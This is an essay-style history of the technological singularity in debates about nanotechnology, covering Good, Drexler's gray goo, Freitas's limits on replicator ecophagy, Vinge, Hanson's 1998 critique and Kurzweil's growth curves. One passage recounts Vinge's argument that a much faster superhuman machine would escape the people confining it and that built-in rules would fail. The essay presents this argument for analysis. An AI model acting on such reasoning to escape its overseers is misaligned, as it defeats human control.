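# The technological singularity in debates about nanotechnology and other emerging risks

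## What "the singularity" means, and what nanotechnology meant when the two ideas met

The technological singularity is a predicted break in history after which present expectations about human life would no longer hold. Some authors expect accelerating technology in general to cause it, while others reserve the word for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The idea dates to the 1950s and reached policymakers largely through the inventor Ray Kurzweil, during the nanotechnology debates of 1986 to about 2010. By 2026 the heads of AI companies were using the word for what they saw happening around them. "Nanotechnology" also had two meanings during the earlier debates, and the dangers people had in mind depended heavily on which one they meant.

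### From an "essential singularity" to an intelligence explosion

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing and died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam's entire account of the conversation is one sentence of paraphrase, and it doesn't make clear which of the two men chose the word. Ulam (1957) had told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed von Neumann's institute in Princeton, that he wrote the first draft of the memoir in haste, so it would be unwise to rely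 heavily on the exact phrasing.

Von Neumann's own views are clearer because he had published them. In *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine, von Neumann (1955) argued that technology was heading into a crisis because the earth is finite. Human reaction times and habits fix how long most undertakings last, so faster machines had mostly enlarged the area that each undertaking affected. For two centuries new territory had absorbed the strain, but now little was left, and the reach of weapons had outgrown the countries that owned them. He expected the crisis to go far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980 and thought that nobody could say how it would end. The crisis he described came from a shortage of room and did not require superhuman minds. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) observed that von Neumann seemed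 to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

The British statistician I. J. Good brought superhuman intelligence into the discussion. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000.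 He estimated that it would be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom another author had valued at no less than £100 billion. But he admitted that he did not know whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, because the human race might survive indefinitely or might become redundant.

The step in this argument that needs the most support is the one from a machine as clever as a person to one that is far cleverer. Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, they could reach ultraintelligence for double the money. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had suggested that the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a human baby would cost many times more,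 but getting from a baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. He considered that there might be a ceiling, since a brain with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organization, but he thought the odds were against it. His guess for the date in that paper was 1978.

### Two kinds of growth

Talk of accelerating progress often runs together two kinds of growth, and only one of them has a singularity in the mathematical sense used here, a date at which the formula becomes infinite. Take a quantity *x* that starts at 1, and a constant *k* of 0.1 a year. In exponential growth, *x* increases in proportion to its own size:

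dx/dt = kx, which gives x = e^(0.1t)

The growth rate stays at 10 percent a year however large *x* gets. After ten years *x* is about 2.7 and after a hundred years about 22,000, but it is finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises as *x* rises. The simplest case is

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = 1/(1 − 0.1t)

The quantity grows at 10 percent a year at size 1, 20 percent at size 2, and 100 percent at size 10. The first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. The total time stays below ten years however many doublings occur, and at year ten the formula divides by zero.

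| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

In year 1 the curves agree to two decimal places, so anyone with rough data from the early years would have trouble telling which curve they were on. The predicted date is also sensitive to *k*. Lowering *k* from 0.1 to 0.09 moves the infinity from year ten to a little after year eleven.

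The hyperbolic formula reaches infinity at year ten and gives minus ten at year eleven, which is not a possible number of people, machines or inventions. The formula must have stopped describing anything at some point before year ten. The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) makes the same point with an example from physics in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*. In an early model of the atom, electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Calculation showed that these electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, when their distance from it would be zero and the attraction infinite. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over the next few decades they worked out quantum theory. Hut adds that when physicists speak of the singularity at the center of a black hole, they mean a place where the present theory of gravity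 fails and an unknown better one should take over.

Hut then applies this argument to the technological singularity, but his example doesn't quite fit. He describes believers in the singularity as extending exponential curves too far, and cites Moore's law (the long run of regular doublings in the number of transistors on a chip). That may well be a mistake, but it is simple over-extrapolation, because an exponential has no singularity to misread. His argument does apply to hyperbolic curves, though even there it doesn't show what would happen instead. Growth in the example above could level off in year eight because some input ran short, or it could climb to a finite level so high that the people living through it would call it a break in history. The formula fails in both cases, so its failure is not evidence for one over the other.

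Good's explosion does not require infinite growth. By "explosive" he meant only far faster than anything that had yet happened in any science, which a finite curve can describe. On the page after the famous sentence, Ulam remarks that von Neumann forecast events by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. The method worked very well for the politics leading up to the Second World War and for the war's military course, but it then led von Neumann to expect another calamity almost at once, which never came.

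### Two meanings of nanotechnology

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research program, defines the field in *About Nanotechnology* as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials can change color, grow stronger, conduct better or react more readily than they do in bulk. These nanoscale materials are the nanotechnology that exists in products. *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a joint study by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, found that the field's various activities had only small size in common, and used the plural for that reason.

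Molecular manufacturing is the proposed building of objects atom by atom with programmable machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had this in mind when he brought the word "nanotechnology" to a wide public in 1986. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who favored developing molecular manufacturing responsibly, distinguished it from making nanoscale materials. Makers of nanoscale materials use large machines to produce simple things, such as particles that block ultraviolet light, which they then mix with mostly ordinary ingredients to make sunscreen. In molecular manufacturing, tiny machines would build the whole product, including more tiny machines. Phoenix and Treder described a desktop "nanofactory" of about a kilogram that could make its own weight in goods, or a copy of itself, within hours. They estimated that this would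 take around 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, comparable to refining aluminum.

Nobody has built a molecular assembler, and Umbrello and Baum (2018) wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that the technology might not be feasible. They did not dismiss it, because living cells already do something similar when ribosomes assemble proteins from instructions, and microscopes with very fine tips can push single atoms into place.

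Molecular manufacturing, much more than better sunscreen, drew the singularity into discussions of nanotechnology. A factory that copies itself grows exponentially. Phoenix and Treder speculated that a nanofactory and everything it needs to run might double in as little as a few days. If the doubling time were three days, one kilogram of factory would become about a million tonnes in three months, even without hyperbolic growth. The same factories might build far better computers, which Phoenix and Treder thought likely to lead to artificial intelligence, and so to Good's machine. Most of the funding, however, went to nanotechnology in the other sense of the word. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, complains that the large majority of US federal support from 2001 on did not go toward atomically precise manufacturing.

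### Two sets of dangers

The worry about nanoscale materials is poisoning. Particles can escape while people use a product, when it breaks, or after they throw it away, and workers may breathe them in. According to the academies' 2004 study, quoted in Times Higher Education's *UK report hails nanotechnology potential, but urges caution vis-à-vis nanoparticles*, the high surface reactivity and ability to cross cell membranes that make some particles useful might also make them toxic. Phoenix and Treder (2008) thought the evidence was far from complete but placed these risks in the familiar range of industrial chemicals. They expected some particles to be mostly harmless and others quite toxic, with none likely to threaten the world. Snodin (2021), in *Nanotechnology*, reached the same view of present-day products but warned that a mature form of the technology could bring highly destructive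 weapons and extremely powerful surveillance.

Molecular manufacturing, if it is possible at all, would pose dangers on a different scale. Phoenix and Treder put war near the top of their list. Nuclear deterrence held during the Cold War, they argued, partly because there were only two main players and because a nuclear program is slow, expensive and easy to spot. A nanofactory would be cheap, easy to hide and able to make copies of itself. Because capacity would double so fast, a lead of a few months might be decisive, which would tempt whoever was ahead to strike before the others caught up. They cited one author who disagreed, arguing that no country would get a clear lead, and they acknowledged that writing the software for smart weapons could slow everything down. They also foresaw economic upheaval, because cheap general-purpose manufacturing combined with robots could take over almost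 all the jobs in factories, mines and transport, perhaps too quickly for societies to adjust. Umbrello and Baum considered benefits as well as harms and leaned toward thinking the technology would do more good than bad, chiefly because of what it might do for the climate, but they did not quantify the effects.

A replicator is anything, living or artificial, that copies itself. Nanotechnology became notorious for "gray goo," an imagined disaster in which artificial replicators consume living matter as they multiply. Phoenix and Treder held that this could not happen by accident. To survive in the wild, a replicator would have to move around, find raw materials, digest them into feedstock and power, and carry a computer large enough to hold its own blueprint. A desktop nanofactory has almost none of those abilities. Somebody might still build such a replicator on purpose, and Phoenix and Treder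 could not rule out a global catastrophe if that happened. At a 2003 workshop described in the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were physically impossible, while some experts asked for more study of ordinary nanoparticles.

### Judging a danger before the first accident

An emerging technology risk is one that people have to judge before there is a record of accidents. Insurers can count car crashes, and toxicologists can test an existing nanoparticle even if nobody has yet fallen ill from it. For molecular manufacturing there is nothing to count or test, and the same was true of Good's machine when he described it. Drexler first raised the alarm about gray goo in 1986, and by 2004 he and Phoenix were calling the accidental version obsolete. Nobody had built a replicator in that time,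 but the designs on paper had changed, and the estimate of the risk changed along with them.

Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, which Umbrello and Baum explain with the Collingridge dilemma, named for a writer on technology policy. While a technology is young, society can still steer it but knows little about what it will do. By the time the effects are clear, careers and institutions have grown up around the technology, and steering it is hard. A rule of caution does not help much either, because it could justify opposing research on molecular manufacturing until somebody shows that it cannot cause a catastrophe, or supporting the research because it might prevent other catastrophes.

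Writers on the singularity have drawn most of their comparisons from evolution. In one, new artificial replicators or robots would displace existing life as an invading species displaces weaker competitors. In another, greater-than-human intelligence would change the world as abruptly as human intelligence did when humans arose. In a third, evolution and technology follow a single accelerating trend that can be extended into the future, which Kurzweil named the law of accelerating returns.

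## 1986 to 1998: two comparisons with evolution, by Drexler and Vinge

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler worried that machines might reproduce faster than living things, and he compared them to an invading species. Vernor Vinge worried in a 1993 essay about minds that might think faster than people, and he compared their arrival to the rise of humans. Both started from natural selection and reasoned that something designed could outpace it, but they drew on different parts of evolution and their arguments have different weaknesses.

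### Drexler's replicator in a bottle

The basic machine in Drexler's book is the assembler, a device smaller than a living cell that would build objects by pressing atoms, or small groups of atoms, into place. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces his description at length. An assembler would look like a box supporting a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A tape running through a reader behind the box would direct the arm's movements, and conveyors would bring it molecules. Drexler said that assemblers would "not be able to build everything that could exist", a remark quoted in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. After 2001, nanoscientists disputed in public whether assemblers could work at all.

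Besides an assembler, a replicator would need a tape describing the whole machine, equipment for processing raw chemicals, several more arms and a simple computer. Drexler counted fewer than 150 million atoms for all this and allowed a billion to be safe. He inferred the arm's speed from its size. An arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can swing back and forth about fifty million times as often, so a million motions a second would be slow, like a person moving an arm once a minute. At a million atoms a second, a machine of a billion atoms would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

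Ten hours is 36,000 seconds. One machine working alone would make 36 copies in that time. If every copy starts copying as soon as it is complete, the population doubles 36 times instead:

2^36 = 68,719,476,736

That is about 69 billion machines. At a billion atoms each, they would together weigh less than two milligrams. Thirty more doublings take a little over eight hours and bring the total to more than a tonne, which fits Drexler's statement that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day. After another twenty hours they would outweigh the Earth.

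This is ordinary exponential growth with a very short doubling time, and the number of machines depends heavily on that time. Without his safety margin, Drexler's replicator of 150 million atoms would have copied itself in 150 seconds. The replicators would then have doubled 240 times in ten hours, producing more machines than there are atoms in the solar system. The calculation gives the growth rate only while resources are sufficient, and it cannot show when they would run short.

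Drexler put his replicator in a bottle of chemicals and remarked that the bottle would run dry long before the numbers became astronomical. A later design in Freitas and Merkle also sits in a special chemical bath and stops multiplying when the chemicals are gone. But the bottle was easily left out when others repeated the example. The home-computer magazine Compute! (1987) repeated the figures of fifteen minutes and 68 billion machines, but its replicators built their offspring from "air or mud". Prepared chemicals supply the right elements and energy in a form the machine can use, while mud supplies neither. The magazine had therefore applied the calculation to a machine that must find its own materials and energy, like a wild organism, rather than one that is supplied with them, like a factory.

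The arithmetic also leaves out heat. The Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* estimated that building a block of product would take roughly as much energy as burning the same mass of wood or coal releases, or about a dollar's worth of electricity per kilogram. In later technical work Drexler used a higher figure, about 100 megajoules per kilogram, for systems that make no special effort to save energy. Either amount is modest for a factory that works slowly, but a replicator has to shed the heat within one copying cycle. At the higher figure, the machines in the bottle would release 50 billion joules in 1,000 seconds as they went from half a tonne to a tonne, which is 50 megawatts, the output of a small power station.

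### Gray goo

Drexler feared that replicators outside the bottle would compete with natural life. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with foliage that nothing could eat. Tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Drexler pointed out that people already had trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies. Such machines need not be gray or gooey. He used the name "gray goo" to convey that replicators able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass, "superior in an evolutionary sense" without being valuable. He concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." Freitas and Merkle name the physicist Freeman Dyson as one of the earliest scientists to express this worry, in a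 1972 lecture.

In the comparison with an invading species, an engineered organism could outcompete natural ones in general, and would spread as rabbits did in Australia. The reasoning is that organisms compete for light and food, and although evolution has made them good at it, engineers can beat them on particular measures, as a solar cell beats a leaf at capturing sunlight.

Drexler's argument is weak where it moves from "on particular measures" to "in general". A solar cell does not grow from a seed, repair itself, resist fungus or make another solar cell out of soil and air. The rabbits could do all the equivalent things when they landed, because their ancestors had evolved the abilities elsewhere. An artificial replicator would have only the abilities its designers gave it. Drexler's argument therefore needs a machine that combines the efficiency of engineered devices with the self-sufficiency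 of organisms. Perhaps somebody could build one, but the success of invading species is not evidence for that.

### How fast could replicators eat the biosphere?

The first systematic estimate came fourteen years later, from Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. Robert Freitas was a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, and "ecophagy" was his word for the eating of an ecosystem. The programmer Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, complained about the title and raised several other concerns, but thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often dealt in generalities.

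Freitas began with a replicator more alarming than Drexler's, with only 70 million atoms and a copying time of 100 seconds. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, and 23 percent of that is carbon, so the biosphere could supply about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of machines made mostly of carbon. If each part of a new machine goes to work the moment it is finished, the total mass grows as

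M = M₀e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first replicator, 1.7 × 10^−18 kilograms, and τ is 100 seconds. The final mass is about 7 × 10^32 times the starting mass. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 76, so the replicators would finish in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

Freitas then looked for things that would slow the machines down, such as distance. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the globe from a single starting point. An attacker who first scattered them across a million release sites could cut that to 40 minutes. Distance therefore protects much better against an accident in one laboratory than against a deliberate release.

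Scarce elements are another obstacle. The designs Freitas examined were 3.7 to 8 percent sulfur by weight, compared with about 0.2 percent for the human body, which he used to represent living matter. Such replicators might take 19 to 41 times as long to make each copy because they would need to collect enough sulfur, though a designer might choose a different composition. Freitas also noted that the fastest bacteria, which double in 15 to 20 minutes, can digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity.

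Freitas considered heat the most restrictive limit. At 100 megajoules per kilogram and 100 seconds per copy, each kilogram of replicators gives off a megawatt. Once their total mass reached 50 million tonnes, they would heat the Earth's surface to a mean of 27 °C, with 99.999 percent of the biosphere still uneaten. They would then have to slow down or heat the planet further. If they held the warming to about 4 °C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months to finish consuming the biosphere.

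Twenty months looks too long by Freitas's own numbers. Four degrees of warming corresponds to about 10^16 watts of extra heat, which over 20 months comes to 5 × 10^23 joules. Elsewhere in the paper, Freitas calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10^23 joules. The discrepancy seems to arise because he counted 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, although less than a quarter of it would end up in replicators. With that corrected, the 4-degree scenario takes four or five months. The warming would still be noticeable, but there would be much less time to respond.

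The heat limit also constrains only replicators whose makers care about being noticed. In Freitas's table, the last doubling takes about 12 days if the surface reaches the boiling point of water. Physics therefore does not rule out Drexler's scenario of a biosphere reduced to dust in days, but the heat itself would be killing everything. More efficient machines would run cooler. Drexler thought dissipation might in theory fall to a thousandth of the usual figure, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this and pointed out that plants, after eons of evolution, still need about 38 megajoules to fix each kilogram of carbon.

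Freitas's conclusion thus depends on somebody watching for the heat and having a defense ready, which he thought would require molecular machines as advanced as the attackers. Freitas and Merkle repeat his judgment that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. Freitas thought machines able to eat the whole biosphere were highly unlikely to arise by accident alone, because building them would take a long and purposeful effort. He saw a nearer danger in a simple replicator that feeds on one uniform material, such as tire rubber or road asphalt. The world's roads hold about 3 × 10^13 kilograms of asphalt, and vehicles would carry the replicators from one source of food to the next.

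### A 747 and a duck

Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer who became a prominent advocate of molecular manufacturing, objected to the biological comparison. In *Biology a misleading metaphor for nanotechnology*, the journalist Howard Lovy, posting as HLovy, reports Merkle's view that artificial replicating systems will resemble living ones about as much as a 747 resembles a duck. Lovy blamed the bad analogy for much of the fear of self-replicating machines.

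A duck finds its own food, heals its own injuries and raises ducklings on any suitable pond. A 747 flies much faster and carries much more, but it needs refined fuel, a long runway, mechanics and a factory with many suppliers. If replicating factories turn out to be like airliners, they will depend on prepared materials and stop when the supply runs out, as Drexler's did in the bottle. Merkle's objection therefore supports Phoenix and Treder's case against accidental gray goo. It is a weaker argument against the danger of a deliberate release, because a machine can be dangerous without resembling anything alive. It also doesn't show that nobody could build a replicator more like a duck.

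Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, found a related difficulty within biology. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* he argues that even a bacterium is not self-sufficient, since it depends on the food web around it. The simplest self-sufficient organism may be the lichen, which grows slowly. Szabo suspected a fundamental tradeoff between generality and speed. If he was right, the bacteria that famously replicate in fifteen minutes are specialists living on prepared food, and gray goo would have to match their speed with a broader diet than any bacterium's.

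### Vinge and the rise of humans

Vinge had no need of replicators. The cause of the coming break, for Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the version of his essay that appeared in *Whole Earth Review*, was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He saw four ways it might come about: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. His argument that this would transform the world can be set out in steps:

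1. Natural selection tests solutions by trying them out in the world. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than selection does its work.
2. Humans can model the world in their heads and ask what would happen if they did one thing or another. They solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could.
3. This difference in speed explains why human life is so unlike the life of animals.
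4. Technology will soon create minds that run such simulations much faster than human brains do, and these minds can create still more intelligent ones in less time.
5. The world is therefore entering a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

Vinge does not state the third step, but the conclusion needs it, and his own essay gives a reason to doubt it. He distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running fast, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than speed. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight for a dog's mind running very fast. Presumably it would not. In that case something other than speed separates people from dogs, and a mind that merely simulates faster than a person need not be as far above people as people are above dogs. The evolutionary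 argument supports weak superhumanity, but the gulf in the conclusion requires the strong kind, which Vinge admitted was hard to say anything precise about.

The comparison also rests on a single case, the rise of human intelligence, so nobody can tell whether another thousandfold increase in speed would have an equally large effect, a smaller one or hardly any. Vinge called it the best analogy he could see, and wrote "I have only analogies to point to" when he discussed what would happen a month or two after the event. Researchers later argued at much greater length about what human evolution implies.

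Vinge based his timing on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In the abstract of his original paper, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year prediction for three decades, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

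He also described how he might be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed. In that case, the computers of the day might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvements. People would have wonderful machines and seem to be in a golden age, but progress would end.

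Vinge admired Drexler's account of how far technology might go but rejected his confidence that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. He compared such a machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. A year of planning would take about half a minute of the jailers' time, and the prisoner would eventually escape. Vinge thought strict built-in rules would not help much either, because they would make the machine less capable and competitors would prefer the dangerous version. Because of this competition, he also doubted that governments could stop the research, even if they were all in deadly fear of it. He considered human extinction a possible result, though not the most frightening one.

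### Hanson tries to pin the idea down

By 1998 there had been thousands of conversations about Vinge's singularity, but the economist Robin Hanson thought they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. Good and Drexler were invited but were not among the thirteen. For two weeks in September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, which was for people with high hopes for technology. Eight of the comments reappeared in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013).

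The philosopher Nick Bostrom identified three separate claims in the use of the word "singularity". "Verticality" is extremely rapid technological progress. "Superintelligence" is the creation of minds greater than human ones. "Unpredictability" is the claim that nobody can know what comes after the singularity. Any of these might be true without the others. If progress became extremely rapid and superintelligence arrived, but people could still foresee much of what followed, it would be unclear whether a singularity had happened.

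Bostrom expected either Vinge's superintelligence or Drexler's mature molecular manufacturing to lead fairly soon to the other. A superintelligence could work out how to build the manufacturing machines, and the machines could make enough computing hardware for a superintelligence, provided that somebody solved the software problem. But he thought molecular manufacturing by itself would not bring a singularity. Progress would be very fast by present standards, though designing complicated products would still be a huge job, and several years would probably pass before most things were made that way. Superintelligence might bring a singularity even without molecular manufacturing.

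Vinge agreed. He expected that without superhuman minds, tools and design problems would become so complex that progress would level off. On this view, Drexler's 69 billion machines could change manufacturing, or end life on Earth, without producing a singularity in Vinge's sense, because doubling the number of machines every fifteen minutes does not by itself produce new designs.

The claim of unpredictability drew the most criticism. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on future technology, had complained before the discussion that many conversations ended with the statement that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity. He thought this stopped inquiry just as calling something the will of God does, and encouraged people to feel helpless. Two other commenters, Damien Broderick and Hanson, quoted him with approval. Bostrom called the claim a mental block and argued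 that if people could know nothing about the consequences of their present actions, they would have no reason to try to make things go well. He thought one could predict quite a lot from the values of whoever built the superintelligence, as long as they made no serious mistake.

Vinge had also compared humans trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they apparently cannot think abstractly about anything. People can think abstractly, and they have language and sciences of the mind, so they may be able to understand a more capable mind. Finney (1998) questioned the comparison with the example of a butterfly, which has no idea what a human being is but avoids large animals, some of which would like to catch it. Its model of them is crude but detailed enough for its needs. People might predict some of what superhuman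 minds do in the same limited way.

Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, and said that over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view of superhuman minds had come to seem increasingly plausible to him. His intuition still favored the strong claim, and he found the milder claim that progress would be qualitatively harder to understand than in the past very credible. He also said that if the change came gradually, thinking ahead about it would be a matter of life and death. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he explained that he had chosen the word "singularity" to mean a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing has to become infinite there.

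Hanson pressed hardest on speed. Vinge had said that simulations faster than the brain could make progress look vertical, and Hanson asked how to measure "progress". If the measure was growth in world output, he saw two problems. Growth had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although brains had not become faster. Over the last century, computers had become enormously faster, but the rate of growth had not increased much. Finney replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power to show an effect, and that output might be the wrong measure, since laboratories could produce ideas faster than society absorbed them. Hanson said that ideas had always been produced faster than society absorbed them. He estimated that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current pace, output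 would double perhaps every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

In his written comment Hanson also examined the idea of a mind that improves itself. Imagine an engineer who works on becoming 1 percent smarter. If each improvement takes the same amount of work, and the smarter engineer does that work proportionately faster, then intelligence *x* follows the equation for hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = kx², and becomes infinite at a finite date. But the engineer will presumably make the easy improvements first. Hanson put this in words, and it can be written by letting D(x) stand for the difficulty of the next 1 percent compared with the first:

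dx/dt = kx²/D(x)

Growth is hyperbolic if difficulty stays constant, only exponential if difficulty rises in proportion to *x*, and linear if it rises with the square of *x*. Hanson's examples suggested that difficulty rises. Average IQ scores had gone up steadily for decades without accelerating, and better design software had made engineers more productive without shortening the doubling time in Moore's law. However, these examples involve people with better tools, and a machine that rewrites its own design might find improvements easier or harder to make.

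Eliezer Yudkowsky, another commenter, had made the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth that Hanson had seen. In it, computers as capable as people take two years to double their own speed. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and their speed reaches infinity after four years. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in computer doubling times. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the series as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument.

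Early in the discussion, Vinge reduced his position to two points, which he repeated in a message near the end of the two weeks. The first was that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the second was that it would bring forms of progress harder to understand than those of the past. He also volunteered that he thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden transition, and the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software systems.

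"O.K. Uncle," Hanson replied. He had hoped for a concept specific enough to argue about, but as far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In Hanson's view, Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speed were not part of the concept, and Vinge was unwilling to defend them. Hanson thought Drexler was in much the same position. Drexler had written at length about nanotechnology but, to Hanson's knowledge, had never publicly defended his private views on how soon it would come and how fast things would then change.

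Some of the missing economics came later, in a review of definitions and mathematical models of the singularity by Sandberg (2009), who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the models he surveyed, even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, and growth would probably also become extremely rapid if minds could be copied like software. Copying avoids the engineer's problem, because a thousand copies of a capable mind can do a thousand times the work without any of them becoming smarter, just as Drexler's replicators multiplied without getting better at replicating.

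## 1999 to 2001: Kurzweil's single curve and Bill Joy's warning

In 1998, Robin Hanson had asked what people were measuring when they said that progress would become explosive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil measured how much computing a thousand dollars would buy and how much time passed between major innovations. He believed that both had been improving at an accelerating pace for as long as they could be measured. He presented this view in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a long essay in 2001, and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). An early copy of the first book alarmed Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, who concluded that some kinds of research should stop.

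### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that any evolutionary process accelerates through feedback, because each stage supplies better tools for the next. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the main animal body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. Once a species could reason and grasp objects, evolution through DNA was too slow to keep up the pace, and the acceleration continued in technology. Kurzweil treated biology and technology as one process, and in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* he called the acceleration a fundamental attribute of any evolutionary process.

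He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total for the century is

(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

Kurzweil's higher figure seems to come from applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade, which gives 20,460 years of progress. He also thought the acceleration was itself speeding up, which would raise the total. The unit is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Measuring the World Wide Web in years of progress requires comparing it with electric light or antibiotics, and Kurzweil had no scale for that comparison. Hanson's complaint about "progress" applies here too.

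Computing gave him firmer ground, because speed and price are easy to measure. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that the speed available per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000. He explained this with a small model. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to *W*, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, so

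dW/dt = aW

This is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then added spending on computers, which he assumed was growing exponentially as well:

dW/dt = ae^(bt)W, which gives W = W₀exp[(a/b)(e^(bt) − 1)]

The growth rate itself then grows exponentially, a pattern Kurzweil called double exponential growth. The solution in his essay is mistaken, because it amounts to a constant raised to a multiple of *t*², so its growth rate rises only linearly. The formula he fitted to the 49 machines is a true double exponential. On that fitted curve, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2050. The doubling time never reaches zero, and computing power stays finite at every date.

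Kurzweil's verbal explanation implies a different equation. He said that resources flow toward a technology because it has become more cost-effective, so spending should depend on how good computers are, but in his model it depends only on time. If spending rose even slightly with *W*, the exponent on *W* would be larger than one and growth would be hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date, which is a mathematical singularity.

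### A staircase of S-curves

Kurzweil accepted that no single technology improves forever. A new method improves slowly at first, then rapidly, and levels off as it nears its limits, so its progress follows an S-shaped curve. He counted five methods of computing since the US census of 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each took over as the one before it neared its limits. He expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, after which three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would continue the trend.

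Kurzweil addressed the objection that exponential growth ends, as it did for rabbits in Australia once food and space ran short. He replied that an evolutionary process has two resources that hardly run out: its own growing store of earlier results and a varied environment that keeps providing new options. He expected the physical limits on computing to matter only after the twenty-first century.

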